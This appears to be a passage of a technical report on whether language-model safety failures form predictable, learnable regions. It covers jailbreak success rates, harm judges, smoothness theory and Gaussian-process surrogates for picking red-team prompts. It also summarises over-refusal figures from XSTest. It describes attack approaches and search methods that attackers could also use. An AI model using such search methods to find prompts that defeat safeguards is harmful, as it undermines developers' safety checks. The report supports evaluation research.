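# Are the Failures of Language Models Predictable? Smoothness and Learnable Structure in Harmful Behaviour

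## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that takes text, the prompt, and generates a reply. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, and the training works on most prompts but fails on some. Finding these failures before release is a large part of safety testing, but the tests cover a tiny share of what users will type. Jones, Tong and colleagues write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a usual test set has hundreds to thousands of prompts, while a deployed model receives billions a day. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025 (UNU, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*). Its maker, OpenAI, has grown since, and reported more than one billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

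Nearly every prompt goes untested, so a claim about untested prompts needs something besides test results. Kaur (2026) gives an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose all the failures lie in a region that testers almost never sample and users sample almost all the time. The test finds no failures, and the deployed model fails on nearly every prompt. Only an assumption that links the tested prompts to the untested ones can rule this out. Even when testers and users draw from the same pool, a test that finds no failures only bounds the failure rate. If 520 independent prompts produce no failure, the rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, because a model failing at that rate would still pass all 520 about one time in twenty. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of safety research priorities, states that the worst behaviour testers find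 is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour.

One candidate for the missing assumption is that failures cluster in regions regular enough for a statistical model that needs little compute to learn them from the tested prompts and predict failures on untested ones. Whether this is true of language models is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a failure.

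### From prompt to harm score

Most test prompts come from red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model, by hand or with software, to find its harmful outputs. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to do this and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. A jailbreak is a change, usually to the wording of a request, that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The standard summary statistic is the attack success rate, which is normally the fraction of harmful requests on a list that testers got the model to answer, not the fraction of attacks that worked.

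*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalises how a response is judged harmful. A system L with settings φ turns a prompt P into a response R = L(P; φ). A judge J, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then considers the prompt and response together and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Many judges first assign a harm score between 0 and 1 and then apply a threshold. A failure is then a response that a stated judge scores above a stated threshold, so changing either the judge or the threshold can change which responses count as failures.

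StrongREJECT, a published set of scoring instructions, is a typical case. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing (c). As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set it out, the harm score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8.

Any refusal scores 0. A response that complies, with ratings of 4 and 3, scores 0.625 and counts as a failure because it exceeds the threshold of 0.5. A compliant response with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5, so it passes.

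A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend more on the choice of judge than on anything else. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods against three open models and compared three judges. Translating requests into low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7% of the time when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. In 31 of the 50 final responses they examined from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English, so the response contained neither a refusal phrase nor a harmful answer. Which judge is stricter also varies by attack. For an attack built on fictional scenarios, the StrongREJECT judge found a 37.3% success rate, while a fine-tuned classifier found no successes.

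A judge's mistakes can have their own pattern, which complicates predicting failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured failure rate as TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where α is the true failure rate, TPR is the fraction of real failures the judge catches, and FPR is the fraction of harmless responses it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same spurious gap can appear between two kinds of prompt if the judge's error rates differ between them. A statistical model could learn to predict that gap, but the gap would come from the judge's errors, not from a difference in how often the prompts cause failures.

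### Why a prompt has a failure probability

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It computes probabilities for the next word, the software uses them to draw a word at random, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw strays from the most likely word. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5 to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the hardware and to the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical responses.

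Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, therefore treats each response as the toss of a weighted coin, with a failure probability that depends only on the model, the prompt and the temperature. This probability averaged about 5.5% over the calibration prompts at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Jones and colleagues define the same quantity as the "elicitation probability". They explain that because it is continuous, and not a yes or no like a single output, two prompts that have produced no failures may still differ in risk by orders of magnitude.

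If a prompt fails with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, that is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of not failing in three tries, so a tester who samples three times will usually mark it safe. Nguyen and colleagues saw this effect with 50 plainly worded requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. The StrongREJECT judge found no successes among them in the main benchmark, but after 100 responses to each request, it found a success for half of them.

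An attack success rate therefore means little unless the number of tries is also reported. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses per request, while the 31% came from a single response.

Most prompts probably have a refusal probability near 0 or 1. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a prior that weakly favours such values for 100 prompts from a public benchmark. Larsen's data fit this assumption reasonably well. On one of his models, 68% of prompts got the same label all 20 times.

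### Harmful requests and harmful responses

This report is about the harmfulness of the response, which is what the judge scores. The harmfulness of the request is a separate property, and either can occur without the other. Larsen chose all 876 of his prompts for being harmful, yet one of his models refused in 83.1% of its responses. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained a program to write prompts that draw toxic text from GPT-2-xl, an early model, and observed that the prompts were fairly benign compared with the completions. Some supposedly harmful prompts also have harmless answers. Chouldechova and colleagues found a benchmark that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it has arguably done nothing wrong, but the benchmark counts the answer as a successful attack.

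This distinction is easy to miss when testing whether failures are predictable. A classifier that recognises harmful requests is simple to build, but it may be little help in predicting which of them the model will answer, and may even predict the wrong ones. In Larsen's data, the model treated prompts with obviously alarming words slightly more consistently (a correlation of 0.18), apparently because it refused them with confidence. It fully complied with requests for copyrighted text, which are mild by comparison, 45.9% of the time.

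### Three landscapes

Judging whether failures lie close together requires a measure of distance between prompts. The usual tool is a text embedding, a long list of numbers that a trained network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A feature map is any rule that turns a prompt into numbers, such as an embedding or ratings on a few chosen scales. The failure landscape is the failure probability as a function over the resulting space, and the failure region is the part of that space where the probability exceeds a threshold.

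Ganguli and colleagues drew an early picture of this kind. They embedded their attacks, squeezed the result into two dimensions and coloured each point by how well the attacker thought the attack had gone. Attacks on the same theme clustered together, though a cluster of topics need not be a cluster of failures. Kaur used embeddings to compare two public test sets with real user queries. The test prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the queries, so the tests crowd into a small part of the space. (The queries came from ordinary use. Real attacks might lie closer.)

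An invented example shows why the arrangement of failures matters. A 10 × 10 grid holds 100 prompts, with similar prompts side by side. For simplicity, each prompt either always fails or never fails, and exactly 16 fail. The failures might form one 4 × 4 block, four 2 × 2 patches that don't touch each other, or 16 single points that don't touch each other. Neither the block nor the patches touch the edge of the grid.

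If we test ten prompts at random, we expect 1.6 failures in each of the three landscapes, with about a 16% chance of finding none. Random testing measures the failure rate, which is the same in all three. The landscapes differ in what we can infer about nearby prompts from the result on one prompt.

| Landscape | Chance that a prompt beside a failure also fails | Tests needed to be sure of touching every failure region |
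|---|---|---|
| One 4 × 4 block | 75% | 4 |
| Four 2 × 2 patches | 50% | 25 |
| Sixteen isolated points | 0% | 100 |

With one block, ten tests are more than enough if the tester already knows that the failures form a single 4 × 4 block. Four well-spaced tests must hit the block wherever it lies, and four more, each chosen using the earlier results, locate its edges. These eight tests show which of the 100 prompts fail. With patches, a hit makes the neighbouring prompts suspect but gives no information about the other patches, and ten random tests miss any given patch about 65% of the time. With isolated points, finding one failure rules out a few neighbouring prompts but otherwise makes the remaining failures no easier to locate. People who compare red teaming to looking for a needle in a haystack, as Casper and colleagues do, have something like this third case in mind.

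Clustering also means that a test set full of paraphrases provides less information than its size suggests, because similar prompts partly repeat each other's results. Kaur applies the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. A clean result on a narrow set of prompts is therefore weaker evidence when failures have the regularity that would let a tester predict results on untested prompts.

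Software testers worked through much of this decades ago. In *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) distinguish a program's failure rate from its failure pattern, and describe blocks, strips and points as the main patterns. The method they survey spreads tests far apart because researchers have repeatedly observed that inputs which make a program fail tend to form contiguous regions. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) likewise reports the view that blocks and strips are likely to be more common than points. This is only partly encouraging, because the method needs a measure of distance between inputs. Numbers have a natural one, but for sentences somebody has to choose it, and a bad choice can hide the pattern. Shuffling the cells of the grid, for example, turns the 4 × 4 block into scattered points without changing the model.

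### The argument in four premises

The case for predicting failures comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Similar prompts fail at similar rates.
2. A feature map can compute the relevant similarity from the prompt, without querying the model about it.
3. An affordable number of queries is enough to learn the landscape.
4. The pattern carries over to new attacks and new models.

If all four hold, testers can anticipate failures that nobody has yet seen.

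The first premise is trivial without the second, since one could always define "similar" to mean "fails at a similar rate". The third can be false even when the first two are true. Covering every 2 × 2 patch takes 25 tests on a flat grid, but the same layout in ten dimensions takes 5^10, or nearly ten million, and embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. The number of tests needed therefore depends largely on whether failures vary along all of those dimensions or only a few. Together, the first three premises support predictions only for more prompts of the same sort on the same model, which would be useful but is much narrower than the conclusion.

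Testers would use the answer to choose their next query, and developers would use it to judge how widely a fix must apply beyond the prompts that exposed the problem. Auditors, whose outside assessments Singapore AISI describes as an emerging pillar of risk management, currently have few grounds for saying what a test that found no failures implies about untested prompts. Attackers can fit the same kind of statistical model to their own queries. Their job is easier because they need only one failure, whereas auditors need to know that none remain, so a rough statistical model could help attackers long before it is accurate enough for auditors.

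## What smoothness means for a function of sentences

A failure landscape is smooth if similar prompts fail at similar rates, so that a small move away from a tested prompt changes the failure probability only a little. For temperature along a metal rod, a small move is a short length, but sentences have no built-in distance between them. Nothing lies halfway between "kill" and "stop", and no prompt can change by less than one character. Anyone who calls a failure landscape smooth therefore has to specify a feature map and a distance.

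Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, charted the failures of three models with two feature maps. One is a standard sentence embedding. The other has two coordinates. A language model rates, from 0 to 1, how indirectly the prompt makes its request and how much authority its framing carries. They state that their claims about continuity and smoothness refer to distances in these spaces, not to the number of words that differ between prompts.

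The number of words that differ between two sentences is also a valid distance. This form of edit distance needs no feature map, but it treats all one-word changes as equal. For example, "kill a process" is one word away from both "stop a process" and "kill a person".

The same model can therefore look smooth under one distance and jagged under another. Units also matter, because doubling every distance halves every slope. A slope means little until we compare it with the typical distance between prompts.

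### Why continuity is an empty claim

A function f is continuous at a point x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some distance δ > 0 such that f stays within ε of f(x) at every point within δ of x. This means that f has no jump at x. Some arguments about language models assume continuity. For example, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that, under some conditions on the space, no continuous filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged can make every prompt safe.

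Under edit distance, every model satisfies the continuity assumption. With δ = ½, the only prompt less than half a word away from x is x itself, so f cannot change within that distance. Continuity in a feature space does restrict f as a whole, but no finite test can refute it. For any finite set of scores at distinct points, the Tietze extension theorem gives a continuous function on the whole space that matches them. On a line, joining the points with straight segments is enough, so scores of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 fit a continuous zigzag. Sixteen isolated failures also fit a continuous function, with a narrow spike at each one.

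Bhatt and colleagues use Tietze's theorem to extend their proof from a finite list of tested prompts to a continuous space. The impossibility holds for any continuous function fitted to the scores. That is correct, but it applies only to the fitted function. The real model need not follow that function between the tested prompts, and the theorem gives no reason to think it does.

### Slopes, length scales and borders

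The claim gains content when it limits how fast f can change. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

holds for every pair of points, where d is the distance between them. Take two prompts 0.1 apart, one with a failure probability of 0.02 and the other 0.92. The slope between them is 0.90 / 0.1 = 9, so L is at least 9. This one pair would refute anybody who had claimed that L was 5.

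Knowing L also lets us predict the failure probability of an untested prompt to within a range. If the prompt is at distance d from a tested prompt with failure probability p, its failure probability must be between p − Ld and p + Ld. Suppose the tested prompt fails 2% of the time and the new one is 0.05 away. The new prompt then fails at most 7% of the time if L = 1, and at most 47% if L = 9. If L = 20, the upper bound is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any failure rate.

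A tester can check a claim about L only if it gives a number in advance, because some L will fit any finite set of scores. Bhatt and colleagues also cite the McShane–Whitney theorem, which fits a Lipschitz function to such a set by taking L to be the steepest slope among the tested pairs. Further tests can raise this estimate but never lower it. In Bhatt and colleagues' runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, it was 11.44 with 9 prompts and 23.63 with 82.

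Sampling noise inflates these estimates too. Suppose a model fails on each of two prompts half the time, and a tester samples 20 responses to each. By chance alone, the difference between the measured failure rates will have a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the prompts lie 0.01 apart, a difference of 0.16 gives an estimated slope of 16, though the true slope is 0.

The Lipschitz constant L depends only on the steepest place in the landscape, which may have little to do with how predictable the rest is. If every prompt to the left of a line fails 2% of the time and every prompt to the right fails 92% of the time, no finite L works, because prompts on either side of the line can be arbitrarily close. Yet copying the failure rate of the nearest tested prompt gives the right answer almost everywhere. A landscape that ripples between 49% and 51%, with one full wave every 0.01 units of distance,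 has a slope that reaches about 6, but a constant guess of 50% is never off by more than one percentage point.

For prediction, the more useful quantity is often the length scale, the distance over which knowing one point's value still helps to predict another's. A common model sets the correlation between the values at two points to exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. The correlation is 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three, so a tested prompt is little help beyond about two. (Statisticians often estimate ℓ from a variogram, which plots how much values differ at each distance.)

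The landscape with the line down the middle is piecewise smooth, meaning that it changes gradually within each region and jumps only at the borders. This may be what we can realistically hope for with language models. If most prompts have a failure probability near 0 or near 1, the landscape must consist mainly of plateaus, with steep ground or jumps between them. A surrogate model can then predict failures well inside a plateau but badly near its edge.

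Piecewise smoothness, like continuity, can hold trivially, though. If the number of pieces is unlimited, every prompt can be its own piece. It would help a tester to know that the pieces are few, and large compared with the gaps between tested prompts.

### Prompts that share a position

If the feature map put the two earlier prompts, with failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.92, at the same point instead of 0.1 apart, a surrogate would have to make the same prediction for both, because it receives only the features. If the two prompts are equally common, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the two probabilities, 0.47. It misses each by 0.45, a squared error of 0.2025.

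More data cannot reduce this error. A million more responses would only make the surrogate's estimate of the mean, 0.47, more precise and reduce its reported uncertainty. With a threshold of 0.5, the surrogate would place both prompts outside the failure region, including the one that fails 92% of the time. For any feature map, the lowest achievable squared error is the variance of the failure probability among prompts that share a point, averaged over all the points.

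Coarse feature maps cause more of these collisions. Munshi and colleagues' two ratings leave out the topic, so a blunt request for a bread recipe and a blunt request for a weapon should get nearly the same coordinates if neither includes a claim of authority. Averaging word vectors, an old way to embed a sentence, loses the word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" land on exactly the same point. Richer embeddings should make exact collisions rare, but a near-collision is almost as bad. If the two prompts lie 0.001 apart, the slope between them is 900, and a surrogate built for much gentler slopes will predict nearly the same value for both.

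A feature map can avoid collisions simply by placing every prompt at distance 1 from every other. Since probabilities differ by at most 1, the Lipschitz constant would then be at most 1 for any model, but testing one prompt would not help predict the model's behaviour on any other. A low Lipschitz constant is therefore evidence of predictability only if the feature map also places many prompts close together.

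### One-word edits

Computer scientists use sensitivity to measure the smoothness of functions of discrete strings. For a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits, the sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete analogue of the smoothness of a continuous function.

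Three standard examples show the range. PARITY, which checks whether the number of ones is even, has sensitivity n at every string, because any flip changes the answer. FIRST, which copies the first bit, has sensitivity 1 everywhere. MAJORITY, which checks whether ones outnumber zeros, resembles a piecewise smooth function. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for MAJORITY which imply that about 84% of 101-bit strings have sensitivity 0, while the remaining 16% or so, where the vote is as close as it can be, have sensitivity 51. The average is about 8, although no string has that sensitivity.

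Most random word swaps produce nonsense, so a version for language should use plausible replacements. In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) had a language model propose ten plausible replacements for a word, and measured how much a classifier's output, on a scale from −1 to 1, varied across them. When they replaced "gorgeous" in the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the variance was 0. The other adjectives are so favourable that every proposed word was compatible with praise, and the classifier rated every version as positive. Replacing "funny" in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" produced anything from "bleak" to "honest", and the variance was 0.58. They also changed whole phrases at once, because replacing all three adjectives in the first review can reverse its verdict even though replacing one cannot.

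The same idea applies to failures, where a prompt's edit sensitivity is how much its failure probability changes when one word changes. Weighting the replacement words by how plausible they are makes sense for movie reviews but is less suitable for attacks, since an attacker may well pick a wording that no ordinary user would produce.

The obvious hard cases are pairs of requests with nearly the same words but opposite implications. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, then made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process becomes one about how to kill a person. They tested models from 2023 on both sets at temperature zero and labelled every response by hand. Three of their results show how differently models can treat the two prompts in a pair.

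| Model | Refuses safe prompts, fully or partly | Fully complies with unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), with its original standing instructions | 59.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, without safety instructions | 1.6% | 64% |

Such pairs need not break a smooth failure landscape, because a refusal is not a failure. GPT-4's behaviour changes sharply between the two sets, from answering to refusing. Its failure probability barely changes, because neither answering a question about Python processes nor refusing to help with murder does harm. Mistral answers most prompts in both sets, so its behaviour changes less, but its failure rate rises from roughly zero to 64%. A small edit to the meaning causes a sharp jump in failure probability only if the model answers both versions.

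Röttger and colleagues found a more troubling kind of pair. When given safety instructions, Mistral refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but readily complied with near-equivalent requests about trans and disabled people. All of these requests are harmful, and those it refused differ from those it complied with in little besides the name of the group.

They attribute most of the mistaken refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. An embedding that puts the Python question right next to the murder question may therefore be a good feature map for predicting Llama 2's refusals, even though it captures meaning poorly, because Llama 2 often treated such questions alike. A feature map for prediction should measure similarity in whatever the tested model responds to, which can differ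 between models.

### What a simple surrogate cannot represent

Some surrogates cannot represent a real jump in failure probability between two nearly identical prompts. Hahn and colleagues prove a limit on how much one word can change the output of any function that averages one vector per word and passes the average through a readout with Lipschitz constant L. If no word vector is longer than C, replacing one word out of n moves the average by at most 2C/n and the output by at most 2LC/n. For a 20-word prompt with C = 1, the readout needs an L of at least 9 to represent a jump of 0.9 caused by a single word. A readout that steep can also magnify changes of wording that make no difference to the model.

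Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, prove something similar for a plain network layer with random weights. Changing one of n words alters the layer's output by a fraction of at most order 1/√n, and a simple model trained on that output cannot learn to distinguish two long texts that differ in one word.

They also show that an attention layer is different. Attention, the central operation in current language models, computes for each position in the text a weighted average over the others, with weights that depend on the content. Even with random weights, some change to a single word can shift an attention layer's output by a substantial fraction however many words surround it, because the changed word can draw most of the attention to itself. This requires word vectors with enough dimensions for the length of the text. The proof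 allows any change to the word's vector, including ones that match no real word, so it shows that large jumps are possible but not that they are common. Still, a language model has attention, and a surrogate that takes little compute may not, in which case the model can have jumps that the surrogate cannot represent.

### Why language models might be fairly smooth anyway

Several results suggest that transformers, the networks built around attention, favour functions of low sensitivity. The intuition is that each word in an average over n words has a weight of around 1/n, so one word in a long text should make little difference. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites earlier proofs that flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant times 1/n.

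Those proofs leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread, so they understate what transformers can do. Transformers learn FIRST well, even though a single bit decides the answer. Layer normalisation makes this possible by dividing by the spread of the numbers, which magnifies small differences when the spread is tiny.

Hahn and Rofin prove that relying on this magnification has a cost. A small nudge to the network's parameters changes the spread, and with it the function that the network computes. For very long inputs and a function with outputs of ±1, they show that even a minute random nudge changes the output by an expected squared amount of at least

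(average sensitivity) / n,

less a term that shrinks exponentially with the width of the network. For PARITY this is close to 1, so almost any nudge ruins the solution. For MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity grows only like √n, the bound falls to nothing. Highly sensitive solutions are therefore isolated points in the space of parameters, and training, which moves through that space in small steps, seems unlikely to settle on them.

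One of their experiments resembles the problem of untested prompts. They generated random functions on 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and then had the transformers label all 1,024. The transformers filled in the strings they hadn't seen in a way that made the functions smoother. Average sensitivity was lower than in the true functions, and the drop was larger when the training set was smaller.

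The tendency also shows up in real text. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, trained small classifiers from scratch to judge whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. They added random noise to one word's vector at a time and counted how often the predicted label changed. On one dataset it changed 15% of the time for an LSTM, an older type of network, and 0.2% for a transformer. On the other, the figures were 9% and 3%. They also found that penalizing sensitivity while training image classifiers lowered it further and made the classifiers more robust to corrupted images. A developer might in principle smooth a language model's landscape in the same way, though nobody in this work tried it on refusals.

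These findings are compatible with those of Bombari and Mondelli, who searched for the single most disruptive change to a word, whereas the low-sensitivity results mostly concern averages. The average is often the wrong summary for safety, because an attacker looks for the unusual change that has a large effect.

### What the theory leaves open after safety training

None of these results concerns a chat model that developers have trained to refuse. Kövér and colleagues, who have the strongest theorem, study transformers with random parameters. They prove that, for long enough inputs, such a network almost surely has some strings that no single flip can affect. The guaranteed number of these strings grows as a power of the input length, with an exponent that depends on the network's width and depth. For the dimensions of LLaMA 7B (a width of 4,096 and 32 layers), the exponent is about 59.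 If inputs of 1,000 bits were long enough for the theorem to apply, it would guarantee some 10^177 insensitive strings out of about 10^301, a tiny share. Their experiments suggest that the true number is far higher. But the theorem also rules out FIRST for long enough inputs, and their own transformers learn FIRST at moderate lengths, so its conclusions may not hold at the lengths people use.

Hahn and Rofin list similar limits. Their proofs cover very long inputs, a single output number, and encoders, which read the whole text at once. Chat models are decoders, which produce a long response word by word, and a judge then scores the whole response. Hahn and Rofin also write that a bias towards low sensitivity does not necessarily help in practice.

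Generating text in steps weakens the argument further. Hahn and Rofin show that a transformer can compute PARITY easily if it writes down the running answer after each bit. Each step then has low sensitivity, even though the final answer has the highest sensitivity possible. Many current models write out their reasoning before they respond, so their responses can be highly sensitive to the prompt even if every step has low sensitivity.

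Safety training may make some borders steeper. It rewards a model for answering the question about the Python process and refusing the one about the person, so it makes the two responses differ more. The low-sensitivity results are consistent with this, since MAJORITY also has a steep border and transformers learn it reliably.

Even if a model's tendency to comply is perfectly smooth, its failures may not be. A model that answers everything has no sensitivity in its decision to comply, yet it fails whenever a request is harmful, and changing one word can make a request harmful. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that when the inputs in the training data contain errors, transformers can learn a simpler function than the true one because they favour low sensitivity. If something similar happens in safety training, a model would learn a smoother rule for refusing than its developers intended,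 and some of its failures would lie where the two rules disagree. The shape of those regions would depend on both rules, but the theory only describes the learned one.

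## Surrogate models and the data they need

A surrogate model predicts the result for an untested prompt from the features and results of tested ones. The Gaussian process is a widely used surrogate that suits cases where only a few prompts can be tested, because it estimates the uncertainty of every prediction. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* calls it "nearly unbeatable" when the relationship between features and results is fairly smooth and the noise is fairly low. Failure landscapes may not meet either condition.

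### A Gaussian process by hand

A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean m, the failure probability that the tester expects of any prompt before running a test. It also needs a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two prompts should agree, given the distance r between them. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, describe a standard family, the Matérn kernels, and suggest that two of them are the most interesting for machine learning. The simpler of these is

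k(r) = s² (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ),

where ℓ is the length scale and s is the prior standard deviation, meaning how far failure probabilities typically lie from m. (The formula that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, print lacks the minus sign, which would make the most distant prompts the most alike. The software they used has a standard Matérn kernel.)

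The kernel's parameter ν controls how rough the modelled landscape is, and the version above has ν = 3/2. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the bell-shaped curve used earlier to illustrate the length scale. That curve describes a landscape without kinks. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) notes that at ν = 0 the value at each point is independent of all the others. This resembles the landscape of isolated failures.

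Suppose the tester has results y for n prompts. For a new prompt x, the surrogate computes one weight per tested prompt, then a posterior mean μ (its prediction) and a posterior variance v:

w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

μ(x) = m + w · (y − m)

v(x) = s² − w · k(x)

K is the table of kernel values between the tested prompts, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each of them, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. Each tested prompt shifts the prediction away from m by its weight times y − m, the difference between its measured value and m. A prompt close to x gets a large weight, but a smaller one if other tested prompts nearby supply the same information.

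Suppose each prompt has a single feature, a rating from 0 to 1 of how indirectly it makes its request. Prompt A, at 0.2, fails 10% of the time, and prompt B, at 0.4, fails 80% of the time. Prompt C is halfway between them, at 0.3, and prompt D is far from both, at 1.0. Let m = 0.2, s = 0.3 and ℓ = 0.2, with no noise for now.

A and B are one length scale apart, so the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.483. C is half a length scale from each, for a correlation of 0.785. By symmetry A and B get the same weight w, and the first formula reduces to w(1 + 0.483) = 0.785, so w = 0.529. Then

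μ(C) = 0.2 + 0.529 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 0.529 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.46

v(C) = 0.09 × (1 − 2 × 0.529 × 0.785) = 0.015.

The square root of the variance is 0.12, so the surrogate predicts that C fails 46% of the time, give or take 12 points. D is four length scales from A and three from B, which gives weights of about −0.01 and 0.04. The surrogate predicts that D fails 23% of the time, give or take 30 points. Before any tests, it predicted 20%, give or take 30 points, so testing A and B provides almost no information about D.

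Testers estimate a prompt's failure probability by counting failures in a small sample of responses. With 20 responses per prompt, the variance of this estimate is at most 0.0125. Using 0.0125 as the noise variance σ² moves the prediction for C to 0.44 and raises its uncertainty to 0.15. With one response per prompt, the noise variance can be as high as 0.25, and the uncertainty at C is then 0.25, almost as high as with no testing.

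The normal distribution also allows impossible values for a probability. At D, it gives a 23% chance that the failure probability is negative. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing generative models, uses the normal distribution despite this defect because a Gaussian process built for yes-or-no results has no exact formulas, and the one tested in the paper often did worse.

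A more serious problem is that, for a fixed kernel, the uncertainty depends only on where the tests lie. The results y do not appear in the formula for v, so even a very surprising result leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Results matter only indirectly, through the choice of m, s and ℓ. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) explains a common method, which is to pick the values that make the observed results most probable. The kernel usually has the same length scale everywhere, and if most tests fall on flat plateaus, the fitted length scale can be long.

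If it came out as 1 instead of 0.2, the surrogate would predict 0.45 for C with an uncertainty of 0.016. If the real landscape jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 somewhere between A and B, the true value at C is one or the other, so the prediction is wrong by about 0.35, or 22 times the stated uncertainty. A surrogate could therefore be badly overconfident near the borders between smooth regions.

### Choosing the next prompt

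A tester can also use the surrogate to decide what to test next. After a first batch of random or evenly spread tests, the tester fits the surrogate, picks the prompt that scores best under an acquisition rule, tests it, refits and repeats. This is Bayesian optimisation, and engineers have used it since the 1960s for problems where each test takes a lot of time or money.

The most common rule is expected improvement. Let b be the highest result so far. Testing x improves on it by f(x) − b if that is positive, and by 0 otherwise. Under the surrogate, the average improvement is

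EI(x) = (μ − b) Φ(z) + u φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/u,

where u is the uncertainty √v, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With b = 0.8, this comes to about 0.0001 for C and 0.003 for D. D scores some 25 times higher in spite of its lower prediction, because the surrogate is nearly certain that C is no worse than B and knows next to nothing about D.

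Expected improvement is designed to find the single worst prompt, whereas a red team usually wants many different failures. Once a prompt makes the model fail every time, no real improvement is possible, and the rule scores new prompts using only the part of the normal curve above a 100% failure rate. Lee and colleagues therefore cap the score to beat at the failure threshold, so that a new failure counts even if the tester has already found a worse one, and subtract a penalty for wording that overlaps with earlier failures.

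A second rule works on the failure region directly. Huang and colleagues define the probable failure region as all prompts for which

μ(x) + β u(x) ≥ λ,

where λ is the failure threshold and β is a number that the tester chooses. They then test the prompt with the largest uncertainty inside that region. Take λ = 0.5. With β = 0 a prompt must be at least as likely as not to exceed the threshold, and neither C nor D qualifies. With β = 0.5, C qualifies (0.46 + 0.06 = 0.52, or 0.53 before rounding) and D does not. With β = 1 both qualify, and the rule picks D, the more uncertain of the two. A low β therefore keeps the search near known failures, and a high β sends it into unexplored territory.

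Under either rule, the tester picks prompts because they look likely to fail or hard to predict, so the share of sampled prompts that fail no longer estimates the failure rate among ordinary prompts.

### Other surrogates

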